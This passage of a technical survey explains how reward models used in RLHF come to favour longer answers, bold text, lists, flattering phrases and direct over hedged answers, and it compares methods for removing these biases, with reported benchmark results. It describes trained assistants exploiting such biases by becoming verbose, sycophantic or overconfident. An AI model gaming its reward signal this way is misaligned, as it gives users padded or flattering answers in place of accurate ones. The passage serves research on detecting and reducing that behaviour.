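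The added pairs are also not strictly counterfactual, because the preferred answer and the rewritten one differ in quality as well as in jargon. If a reward model already ranks the original pair correctly by a wide margin, it will probably rank the new pair correctly too, and the update will be small. Pairing an answer with its own jargon-heavy version would isolate the effect of jargon. Zhang and colleagues needed so few such pairs to create a bias that this would probably be a much stronger intervention, and it would make overcorrection easier.

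Another weakness is that GPT-4o wrote the rewrites for both training and testing, using the same instructions. The reward models may therefore have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the corrected scores.

### Splitting the score into two heads

ODIN, a design that Chen, Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, leaves the pairs alone and gives the reward model two final linear layers, or heads, on one shared representation. One head produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. In outline, the loss is

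loss = −log σ(d_Q + d_L) + λ · ( |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length) ),

where d_Q and d_L are the winner's score minus the loser's on each head, ρ is the correlation across the responses in a training batch, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss applied to the sum of the two scores. The second pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation towards one. After training, developers discard the length head and fine-tune the assistant against r_Q alone.

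When longer answers win more often, penalizing a single reward head for correlating with length would work directly against the Bradley–Terry loss. A separate length head, r_L, can account for those wins, so r_Q can fit what remains in the labels.

The method suits length because nearly every response has a different length, so every batch contains information about the correlation. It is less suited to bold text, which may be rare. Suppose bold text raises a response's score by one standard deviation. If half of the responses contain bold text, the correlation between bold text and score is 0.45, but if only 1% contain it, the correlation is 0.10. In a batch of 32 responses, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.18 in either direction. At the 1% rate, about 72% of such batches would contain no bold text, so there would be no correlation to calculate. The penalty therefore barely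 detects a strong preference for a rare property, although a policy can later make that property common. Larger batches, or extra examples with the property, would strengthen the signal.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the two-head design to formatting and had to deal with this sparsity. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested the adapted version on UltraFeedback pairs mixed with format-biased pairs. An ordinary reward model trained on this mixture preferred the bold version of an answer 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. The two-head model's rates were 50.5% and 53.0%, close to the 50% expected from a model that ignores format. Its average accuracy over the four parts of RewardBench was 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the ordinary model. Deleting the format-biased examples also removed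 the preference, but average accuracy fell to 78.4%.

### Fitting a curve instead of a straight line

A correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Suppose short, medium and long answers are equally common, and a reward model gives medium ones an extra point. Score and length then have a correlation of zero, so the two-head loss does not correct this bias, and a policy can still gain a point by writing medium-length answers.

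Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, let a second network find the shape of the relationship. They first trained an ordinary reward model and allowed it to pick up a length bias. They then trained a small network that sees only a response's length in tokens and outputs a predicted score r̂(length), adjusting it until its predictions correlated as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores. Finally, they trained the reward model further on

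loss = Bradley–Terry loss + |ρ(r, r̂(length))|.

Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps each, so the fitted curve stays current as the reward model changes. If the small network fits well, the penalty is zero only when the average score is the same at every length, a stricter condition than zero correlation with length itself.

In the fitted curve, scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. The curve resembles the one for Hosking's crowdworker ratings, so part of its shape may reflect what people want.

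Zhao and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on 30,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, and trained ODIN on the same data for comparison. The preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of the test pairs. The table gives accuracy separately for pairs where the preferred answer was longer and pairs where it was shorter.

| Reward model | Qwen, preferred longer | Qwen, preferred shorter | Gemma, preferred longer | Gemma, preferred shorter |
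|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The standard Gemma model did worse than guessing on pairs where the preferred answer was shorter. Its accuracy on these pairs was 33 points lower than on pairs where the preferred answer was longer. ODIN narrowed this gap to 20 points, and the fitted curve narrowed it to 3. Overall accuracy does not reveal this difference, since it changed by at most 1.4 points and was slightly higher with ODIN than with the fitted curve. When the Qwen reward models picked the best of eight answers, ODIN mostly shifted the choice from long answers to medium ones, as one would expect from a method that checks only for a linear relationship between length and reward. The fitted-curve model chose short answers more often.

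### Penalising any dependence on the property

Even a perfectly fitted curve controls only the average score at each length. The scores of long answers could still be more spread out, and best-of-n would then select long answers more often. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) penalises any difference between the distributions of scores at different lengths.

They want the score to stay the same when only the length changes. Ordinary data can't test this directly, so they enforce something that follows from it under their causal assumptions, namely that scores are statistically independent of length. They sort responses into bins by length, using 10, 20 or 30 bins, and train on

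loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of bins. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares two distributions by searching a family of functions for the one whose average differs most between them. For a property that is either present or absent, two bins are enough. Wang and colleagues note that independence is necessary for a score to be unbiased in their sense but doesn't guarantee it.

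Li and colleagues apply the penalty to the internal representation in a method called DIR. Its aim is to minimise mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For each pair, a small classifier receives Δh, the preferred answer's representation minus the rejected one's, and predicts whether the preferred answer is the longer of the two. The reward model then trains on

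loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ · average of [ log q(b | Δh) − average over b′ of log q(b′ | Δh) ],

where q is the probability that the classifier gives to a label, b is the pair's true label and b′ runs over the labels of all the pairs in the batch. Suppose the preferred answer is longer in half of the pairs. If the classifier gives the true label a probability of 90%, the penalty for that pair is ½·ln 9, about 1.10. If it can only guess, the penalty is zero. The reward model thus learns a representation that hides which answer was longer. The classifier trains again on each new batch, so that it remains a good test. (The paper prints the penalty with a minus sign, which taken literally would reward the dependence. This must be a misprint, since the text describes minimising it.)

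Removing length from the whole representation is more than necessary, because the final layer could ignore the entries that track it. The classifier's label is also coarse, because an answer that is ten tokens longer gets the same label as one that is 500 tokens longer. But the same procedure works for any property that can be written as a label. Training took 67 minutes, compared with 50 for an ordinary reward model.

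DIR removed formatting bias as well as the two-head model did (51.2% for bold text and 52.0% for lists) and had a higher average accuracy on RewardBench, at 88.7%. Its effect on length bias was smaller. Li and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Skywork data and measured the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench. DIR had the lowest correlation of the methods they compared, but it was still 0.468, compared with 0.533 for ordinary training.

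The preferred answers in the Skywork data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, and Li and colleagues infer that Bradley–Terry training produces a preference for length even when the labels don't favour longer answers. The correlation between length and reward is weak evidence for this because it seems to pool responses to different prompts. Fein's audit found that pooled correlations can be large even when the correlations within prompts are close to zero.

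Li and colleagues tested flattery by adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of answers, usually the preferred ones, in 80% of the pairs in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. They then compared accuracy on normal test pairs with accuracy on pairs where the rejected answer had the phrase. The ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 79.7%, while DIR's fell only from 87.2% to 86.2%. They also tested the reverse, with the phrase usually added to the rejected answer. With 40% of pairs affected, DIR's accuracy rose from 87.4% on normal pairs to 93.9% on pairs with the phrase, while the ordinary model's rose from 86.0% to 88.9%. A reward model that ignored the phrase would have scored the same on both kinds of pair, so DIR apparently learned to penalise the phrase more heavily than the ordinary model did in that setting.

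### When better answers really are longer

When better answers tend to be longer, forcing the correlation between score and length to zero goes too far.

The earlier example with a noisy reading of quality, m, shows by how much. Quality and length had a correlation of 0.5, and the noise had a variance of 1. The reading m contains no bias, but it still correlates with length, because quality does. The score that removes this correlation is

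m − 0.5·L,

which penalises length directly. It picks the better answer in 69% of ordinary pairs, compared with 75% for m alone. If a policy then varies length independently of quality, the corrected score is right 73% of the time and m is still right 75% of the time. The corrected score also gives the policy a reason to write short answers regardless of quality. ODIN, the fitted curve and the basic version of the causal penalty all push the reward model towards this score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, noting that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

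Wang and colleagues also tried a conditional version, which compares the length bins separately among preferred responses and among rejected ones. Suppose a reward model gives every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0. If longer answers win more often, the basic penalty applies to this model because long answers score higher on average. The conditional penalty doesn't, because every answer within each group gets the same score regardless of length. DIR is similarly tolerant, since its classifier's input is always the preferred answer's representation minus the rejected one's.

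The conditional version can also fail. In a test on sentiment in film reviews, Wang and colleagues built training data in which every positive review mentioned a particular subject, such as music. An assistant trained with an ordinary reward model correctly classified 74.0% of the test reviews that mentioned music. The conditional penalty lowered this to 55.7%, only a little better than guessing, while the basic penalty raised it to 88.4%. On restaurant and shoe reviews, the conditional penalty did about as well as the basic one or better. The experiment concerned subject matter instead of style, but it suggests that developers can't choose between the two versions from theory alone.

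How much a reward model should weigh length also depends on the request. ALBM, which Bu and colleagues published in 2025, adds a component that analyses the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly. This method could in principle allow a long essay while discouraging a long answer to a yes-or-no question.

With the other methods, developers control the trade-off mostly through λ. Li and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 10 and settled on 1. At that setting, DIR was right on 88.9% of the RM-Bench pairs in which the better answer had the more elaborate style and 47.9% of those in which the worse answer had it. At λ = 10, the figures were 74.9% and 64.4%, so the gap shrank from 41 points to 10. But accuracy on RewardBench fell sharply, which they call over-correction. The model still did better when the better answer had the more elaborate style, so the bias hadn't reversed, but the model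 had lost information that was useful on that benchmark.

### Properties that nobody named

Counterfactual augmentation needs an instruction for exaggerating the property, the two-head design needs a number for each response, and the causal penalty and DIR need bins or labels. None of these methods detects biases that developers haven't thought of, and correcting one bias can strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues found an example in OffsetBias, the debiased version of FsfairX, whose developers had not addressed formatting. Its preference for bold text was 77.5%, down from 95.5% in FsfairX, but its preference for lists was 84%, up from 68.5%.

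Penalising several properties together is possible but weakens each correction. Li and colleagues combined DIR's penalties for length and flattery on HelpSteer3 data in which 40% of the pairs contained the flattering phrase:

| Training | Accuracy when the rejected answer flatters | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.6% | 0.481 |
| Penalty for flattery only | 88.6% | not reported |
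| Penalty for length only | not reported | 0.424 |
| Both penalties | 84.4% | 0.445 |

With both penalties, the gain on flattery was less than a third of the gain with the flattery penalty alone. But overall accuracy on RM-Bench was highest with both, at 70.0%, compared with 67.3% for ordinary training.

### Whether trained assistants improve

A less biased reward model is useful only if the assistant trained with it writes better answers. Zhao and colleagues used their reward models to relabel 8,000 preference pairs, then trained an assistant on the new labels with DPO. The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval against the model before DPO.

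| Reward model used for the labels | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 254, 58.6% | 267, 57.4% |
| ODIN | 244, 58.9% | 214, 58.0% |
| Fitted curve | 174, 62.2% | 189, 59.5% |

The fitted curve shortened answers by about 30% for both models. Its gains in win rate are less certain, because a win rate on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points. But the judge rated the shorter answers no worse, and the Qwen assistant also scored slightly higher on two other benchmarks. ODIN shortened the Gemma assistant's answers considerably but the Qwen assistant's hardly at all.

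Li and colleagues ran PPO from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested the result on nine knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks. The average score rose from 62.8% to 66.2% with DIR, compared with 63.9% with ALBM and 63.3% with Skywork's own reward model. Most of DIR's gain came from one trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Without that benchmark, the average gain shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.9. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many new facts, so the model probably became better at giving answers in the expected form. When PPO started from a weaker model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, DIR's gain was 3.6 points and more evenly spread across the benchmarks.

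The assistant trained with DIR also wrote shorter answers to a set of difficult prompts, averaging 679 tokens, compared with 722 with ALBM and 754 for the baseline. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 19.7%, compared with 13.2% with Skywork's reward model. Without the length control, the rate was 31.3%, so the assistant's answers must still have been considerably longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. When Li and colleagues added the penalty to DPO instead, the assistant did better than with ordinary DPO but still won fewer than half of its comparisons with the starting model. They tested the corrections for format and flattery only on reward models.

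Wang and colleagues trained assistants for every bias they studied. For length, they compared 60 settings of the causal penalty with 56 settings of ordinary training, most of which subtracted an explicit length penalty from the reward. The assistants trained with the causal penalty generally won more often against the supervised starting model. Both methods received a similar amount of tuning, so this comparison is fairer than one with a single untuned baseline.

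Their result on flattery looks stronger. They built training data in which "Yes, you are right." introduced the preferred answer 80% of the time, trained assistants with PPO, and drew 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, for 92.7% of the prompts, all 50 responses contained the phrase. The basic penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%.

But requiring all 50 responses to contain the phrase exaggerates the difference. If the phrase appeared independently and equally often for every prompt, a rate of 92.7% would mean that 99.8% of individual responses contained it, and a rate of 19.8% would mean that 96.8% still did. Prompts probably differ, so the real fall may be larger, but the published percentages aren't enough to tell. In the prompts that Wang and colleagues describe, the user also suggests the correct answer, so the phrase is true. The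 experiment therefore shows how well the penalty removes a verbal habit, not whether the assistant would stop agreeing with a user who is wrong.

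## Correcting the scores of a finished reward model

A developer who downloads a reward model may lack the data or computing power to retrain it, but can still correct its scores. The simplest corrections use only the score and length of each answer. Others change the model's activations while it scores an answer.

### A fixed price per token

The most basic correction charges for length:

corrected score = r(x, y) − α · length.

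A common choice is α = 0.001 per character, which subtracts one point for every 1,000 extra characters. The effect of this penalty depends on how widely the reward model spreads its scores. When Fein and colleagues scored RewardBench 2, preferred responses averaged 2.8 points more than rejected ones with the Allen Institute's model and 10.7 points more with the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B. A one-point penalty is therefore more than a third of the average gap for the Allen Institute's model but less than a tenth for the Skywork model.

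A constant penalty per token also fails when the relation between length and score is curved. In the curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted, scores rose up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off. If scores rise by one point over those 100 tokens, cancelling the rise takes a penalty of 0.01 points per token. A 400-token answer then loses three points relative to a 100-token answer that the reward model had scored the same.

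The relation between length and score can also vary by prompt. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models score longer answers to open-ended questions slightly higher but penalise heavy padding in maths, so a length penalty that corrects the first tendency makes the second worse.

### Subtracting the average score at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, replaced the fixed price with a curve estimated from the reward model's own scores. They assume that each score is a sum,

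r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(length),

where r* is the score without the bias and b is a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate b, they collect a batch of scored responses and find the average score at each length. Few responses have exactly the same length, so they use local regression. For a given length, the method takes the responses closest to it in length, gives the nearest ones the most weight, fits a straight line through their scores and reads off the line's value at that length. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers.

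Suppose an answer of 100 tokens scores 1.0 and one of 300 tokens scores 1.6. If the average scores at those lengths are 0.8 and 1.7, the corrected scores are

1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and 1.6 − 1.7 = −0.1.

The short answer scores higher than is typical for its length and the long one slightly lower, so the correction reverses their order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the long answer's chance of being preferred falls from 65% to 43%.

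The method needs no preference labels, and correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor. It requires b to change slowly with length and true quality to be the same, on average, at every length. When better answers really are longer, it therefore removes deserved credit, as the training penalties do.

Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench. Their main reported gain, an average of 3.11 points, comes from applying the fixed penalty first and then the calibration. The calibration alone lowered five models' RewardBench scores, by about one point at worst. It reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and response length from 0.293 to 0.023, while the fixed penalty only reduced it to 0.209. The calibration was almost certain to do well on this measure, because the researchers fitted its curve to the same responses they used to measure the correlation.

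The same procedure works for any property that code can count. Correcting for the number of lists instead of length raised RewardBench scores by 1.86 points on average.

The researchers also used corrected scores to label pairs for DPO. Compared with using the original scores, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct and about 7 points for Gemma 2 9B.

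### Fixing the units that track format

Shinoda and colleagues intervene inside the network instead. Their method, Causal Intervention for Reward Models (CIRM), looks for individual units whose activations vary with one of five properties: the answer's length, the number of paragraph breaks, the share of its words that also appear in the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text.

CIRM first runs 500 RewardBench examples through each reward model and calculates the rank correlation between every unit's activation at the last token and each property. It then selects the units with the strongest positive and negative correlations for each property. When the reward model scores an answer, CIRM replaces those units' activations with their median values from the 500 examples. A long answer and a short one then have identical values in the units that best track length. Most of these units were in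 the early layers.

A search for the best settings selected about 21,500 units in GRM (1.7% of the total) but only 1,900 in FsfairX (less than 0.1%). The table compares CIRM with the two length corrections on RM-Bench, where style favours the better answer in the easy split and the worse one in the hard split.

| Correction | GRM, easy | GRM, hard | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
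| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Fixed charge | 84.0% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Calibration | 69.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

Calibration nearly equalised the two splits for GRM but overcorrected FsfairX. CIRM avoided any large loss on the easy split, mostly because it changed so little. CIRM's effect on RewardBench was also tiny. When the preferred answer was shorter, CIRM raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 78.0%, whereas calibration raised it to 86.0%. CIRM raised overall accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points, well within the margin of error.

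Shinoda and colleagues put more weight on the assistants they trained. They used each version of the reward models to label pairs for DPO, and these are the AlpacaEval results for Llama 3 8B Instruct with labels from FsfairX:

| Correction | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| Fixed charge | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
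| Calibration | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
| CIRM | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

They tried four combinations of assistant and reward model. In all four, the crude fixed length penalty gave the highest length-controlled win rate but lowered the ordinary win rate. CIRM raised the length-controlled rate in all four and the ordinary rate in three. They think the lower ordinary rates suggest that the length corrections penalised long answers too much, but the judge in that comparison is GPT-4 Turbo, which has its own length bias.

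The gain in the table is also hard to attribute to less bias. FsfairX preferred the longer answer in 63.2% of the labelled pairs without CIRM and 63.4% with it, and the shares for the other four properties barely changed. The 1.7-point rise in win rate is about one standard error, so it may be chance. The evidence that CIRM reduces bias is stronger for GRM, which preferred the longer answer in 54.9% of pairs without CIRM and 51.7% with it, and the answer with more exclamation marks in 67.6% without it and 61.9% with it.

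*SteerRM* (2026) does something similar with the features of a sparse autoencoder. It compares responses written in different formats, identifies the features that respond to format and suppresses them during scoring.

### Projecting out a direction

A property may be spread over many units, none of which tracks it well. Fein and colleagues therefore look for a direction in the whole representation h. For length, they take verbose and concise correct solutions to the same maths problems and calculate

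p = (average h of verbose solutions − average h of concise solutions), scaled to length 1.

They then remove the part of every answer's representation that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p·h) p.

If the final layer is linear, the corrected score is

w·h′ = r − (w·p)(p·h).

The second term is the answer's position along the verbose direction, p·h, multiplied by the reward model's weight on that direction, w·p. The weight can have either sign, so the same procedure corrects a reward model that favours verbosity and one that penalises it. If w·p is −0.5, a verbose answer with p·h = 3 loses 1.5 points and a concise one with p·h = 1 loses 0.5. Removing the term removes this one-point difference in penalty.

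For hedging, they built a second direction from answers with and without the stock hedge from their audit. The table shows how much accuracy changes, in percentage points, when the correct answer is verbose or hedged, before and after correcting for that bias. An unbiased reward model would have zeros in the verbose columns.

| Reward model | Verbose, before | Verbose, after | Hedged, before | Hedged, after |
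|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | −9.4 | +3.6 |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | −22.6 | −0.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | −27.1 | −0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | −23.1 | −1.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | −30.6 | +1.5 |

The length correction worked on four of the five models and hardly changed the Skywork model built on Llama. The same language model wrote the verbose solutions used to build and test the direction p, so p may partly capture that model's style of padding. But the correction also had the expected effect on RewardBench 2, where it cut the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length from 0.61 to 0.07.

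Removing a reward model's preference for direct answers over hedged ones can improve its judgement. Before the correction, the Skywork model built on Llama preferred direct answers to general-knowledge questions about 99% of the time, whether or not it could identify the correct answer. Afterwards, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer 65% of the time on questions it had ranked correctly and 34% of the time on those it had ranked incorrectly. The model evidently had some information about its own reliability, which the preference for directness had hidden.

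Accuracy on RewardBench 2 averaged 70.1% before correction, 69.3% after removing the length direction and 70.1% after removing the hedging direction. The length correction lowered accuracy most for DeBERTa and the Allen Institute's model, by about two points each. Fein and colleagues conclude that the corrections do no significant harm, but their test ruled out only losses of five points or more, and five points is roughly the spread among the top five models on that leaderboard.

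Removing too much can do damage, however. In the test with appended confidence labels, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B. For the one built on Llama, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13, but it didn't change when only half of the component was removed. Developers therefore have to tune how much they remove for each reward model.

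*BiasReducer* makes much the same edit directly to the final layer:

w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C.

The method sets C to the direction in h that varies together with a learned measure of the property. It chooses λ separately for each property, subject to a limit on how much accuracy may fall on ordinary preference pairs. Setting C = p and λ = 1 instead gives the same scores as the projection. For each new dataset, the method ranks the properties by how strongly they affect the scores, without using labels, and applies at most a few edits. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% for a retraining method. A gain on the hard split alone could also reflect overcorrection.

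### Removable and resistant biases

Fein and colleagues divide biases by whether removing one direction is enough to correct them. They class length, hedging and answer position as removable, and sycophancy and sensitivity to a particular language model's style as resistant. Answer position is where the correct answer appears in a list of options. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models favoured the first.

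For sycophancy, they built a direction from answers that agree or disagree with a user's suggestion. Removing it reduced both harmful and helpful agreement in the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B, tested on a collection of reasoning tasks called BIG-bench. Before the correction, a wrong suggestion misled the model on 36.5% of the questions it otherwise got right, and a correct suggestion helped it on 57.0% of the questions it otherwise got wrong. The correction cut these rates to 16.0% and 16.8%. The result was worse for the Allen Institute's model on maths, where the first rate rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and the second fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

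Whether the first tradeoff is bad depends on how often users are right. A reward model that ignored all suggestions would benefit little from the correct ones, and some developers might accept that.

As a second test of the division, they trained a linear classifier to separate two kinds of answer using the answers' representations, then removed the direction it used and trained a second classifier. For verbose and concise answers scored by the Allen Institute's model, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so one direction held nearly all the information. For sycophancy, the first classifier's AUC was only between 0.49 and 0.77.

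The two tests differ, though, because the sycophancy classifier had to separate agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one, which requires knowing the answer to the question. Agreement itself may well lie along a single direction. If it does, projecting out that direction would also remove the information that is useful when the user is right.

The other categories are also inconsistent. For style, the first classifier scored 0.66 to 0.85, but after one removal the second was close to chance for four of the five reward models, much as for length. Position is classed as removable, but on multiple-choice maths the correction left the Skywork model built on Llama as uneven across positions as before. The categories are a useful guide to what to try first, but developers should test each reward model separately.

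### Choosing among answers to one prompt

A correction based on a calibration curve from many prompts can create a bias towards short answers when best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose answers to one prompt are about 50 tokens long and score around 0, answers to another are about 400 tokens long and score around 2, and length makes no difference to the score within either prompt. Across the pooled data, scores rise by 2/350, or about 0.006, points per token. Subtracting that trend lowers a 450-token answer's score by 0.57 points relative to a 350-token answer's when both answer the second prompt.

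Fein and colleagues found this pattern with 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, after fitting both methods on other prompts. Calibration cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the answers, but raised it from 0.10 to 0.12 within prompts. Projection reduced the within-prompt correlation to 0.04. The length-controlled win rates in the table compare the answer chosen by the corrected reward model with the one chosen by the original.

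| Reward model | Correlation within prompts: original | Calibration | Projection | Win rate: calibration | Win rate: projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

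Projection did better on four of the five models. On the fifth, the Allen Institute's model, the correlation went almost to zero, but the model's choices got worse.

On maths problems, calibration pushed all four newer models towards longer solutions instead. Harder problems probably get longer solutions and lower scores, so scores fall with length across the pooled data, and subtracting that trend rewards length. The accuracy of the chosen solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for the Allen Institute's model. Projection raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, and the four newer models changed by no more than 0.2 points.

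These results don't contradict the DPO gains that Huang and colleagues reported, although DPO labels also come from comparing answers to the same prompt. Their experiments used older reward models, including FsfairX, which have a stronger length bias. When the bias within prompts is already small, a correction fitted across prompts can easily be larger than the bias. Subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve should avoid the problem in the example.

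### Training a policy on corrected scores

A policy in training can move further from the original answers than best-of-n can, and may exploit any biases the correction left in place. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on scores from the Skywork model built on Llama, with a fixed penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to each prompt.

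With the largest length penalty, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left both at their starting levels, so the penalty caused these changes. Stated confidence may have risen because hedging makes answers longer. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain, since multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

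*BiasReducer* had better results with GRPO, using a reward model built on Mistral 7B. Training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on the original scores raised its sycophancy rate from 0.06 to 0.11, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5, while training on the edited scores lowered it to 0.03. Answers averaged 291 words instead of 318, at the same judged quality. This suggests that linear edits can reduce some sycophancy, although the judge rated flattery in ordinary answers, not whether the model gives in to a wrong suggestion. The judge rated only quality, verbosity and sycophancy, so a shift towards overconfidence could have gone unnoticed.

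*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out such side effects, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same and varies only the policy's starting point. Depending on that starting point, the correction succeeds without side effects, succeeds while strengthening another bias, moves the bias elsewhere without any gain, or lowers true quality. The paper therefore recommends running best-of-n or a short training run from at least two different starting policies, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers.
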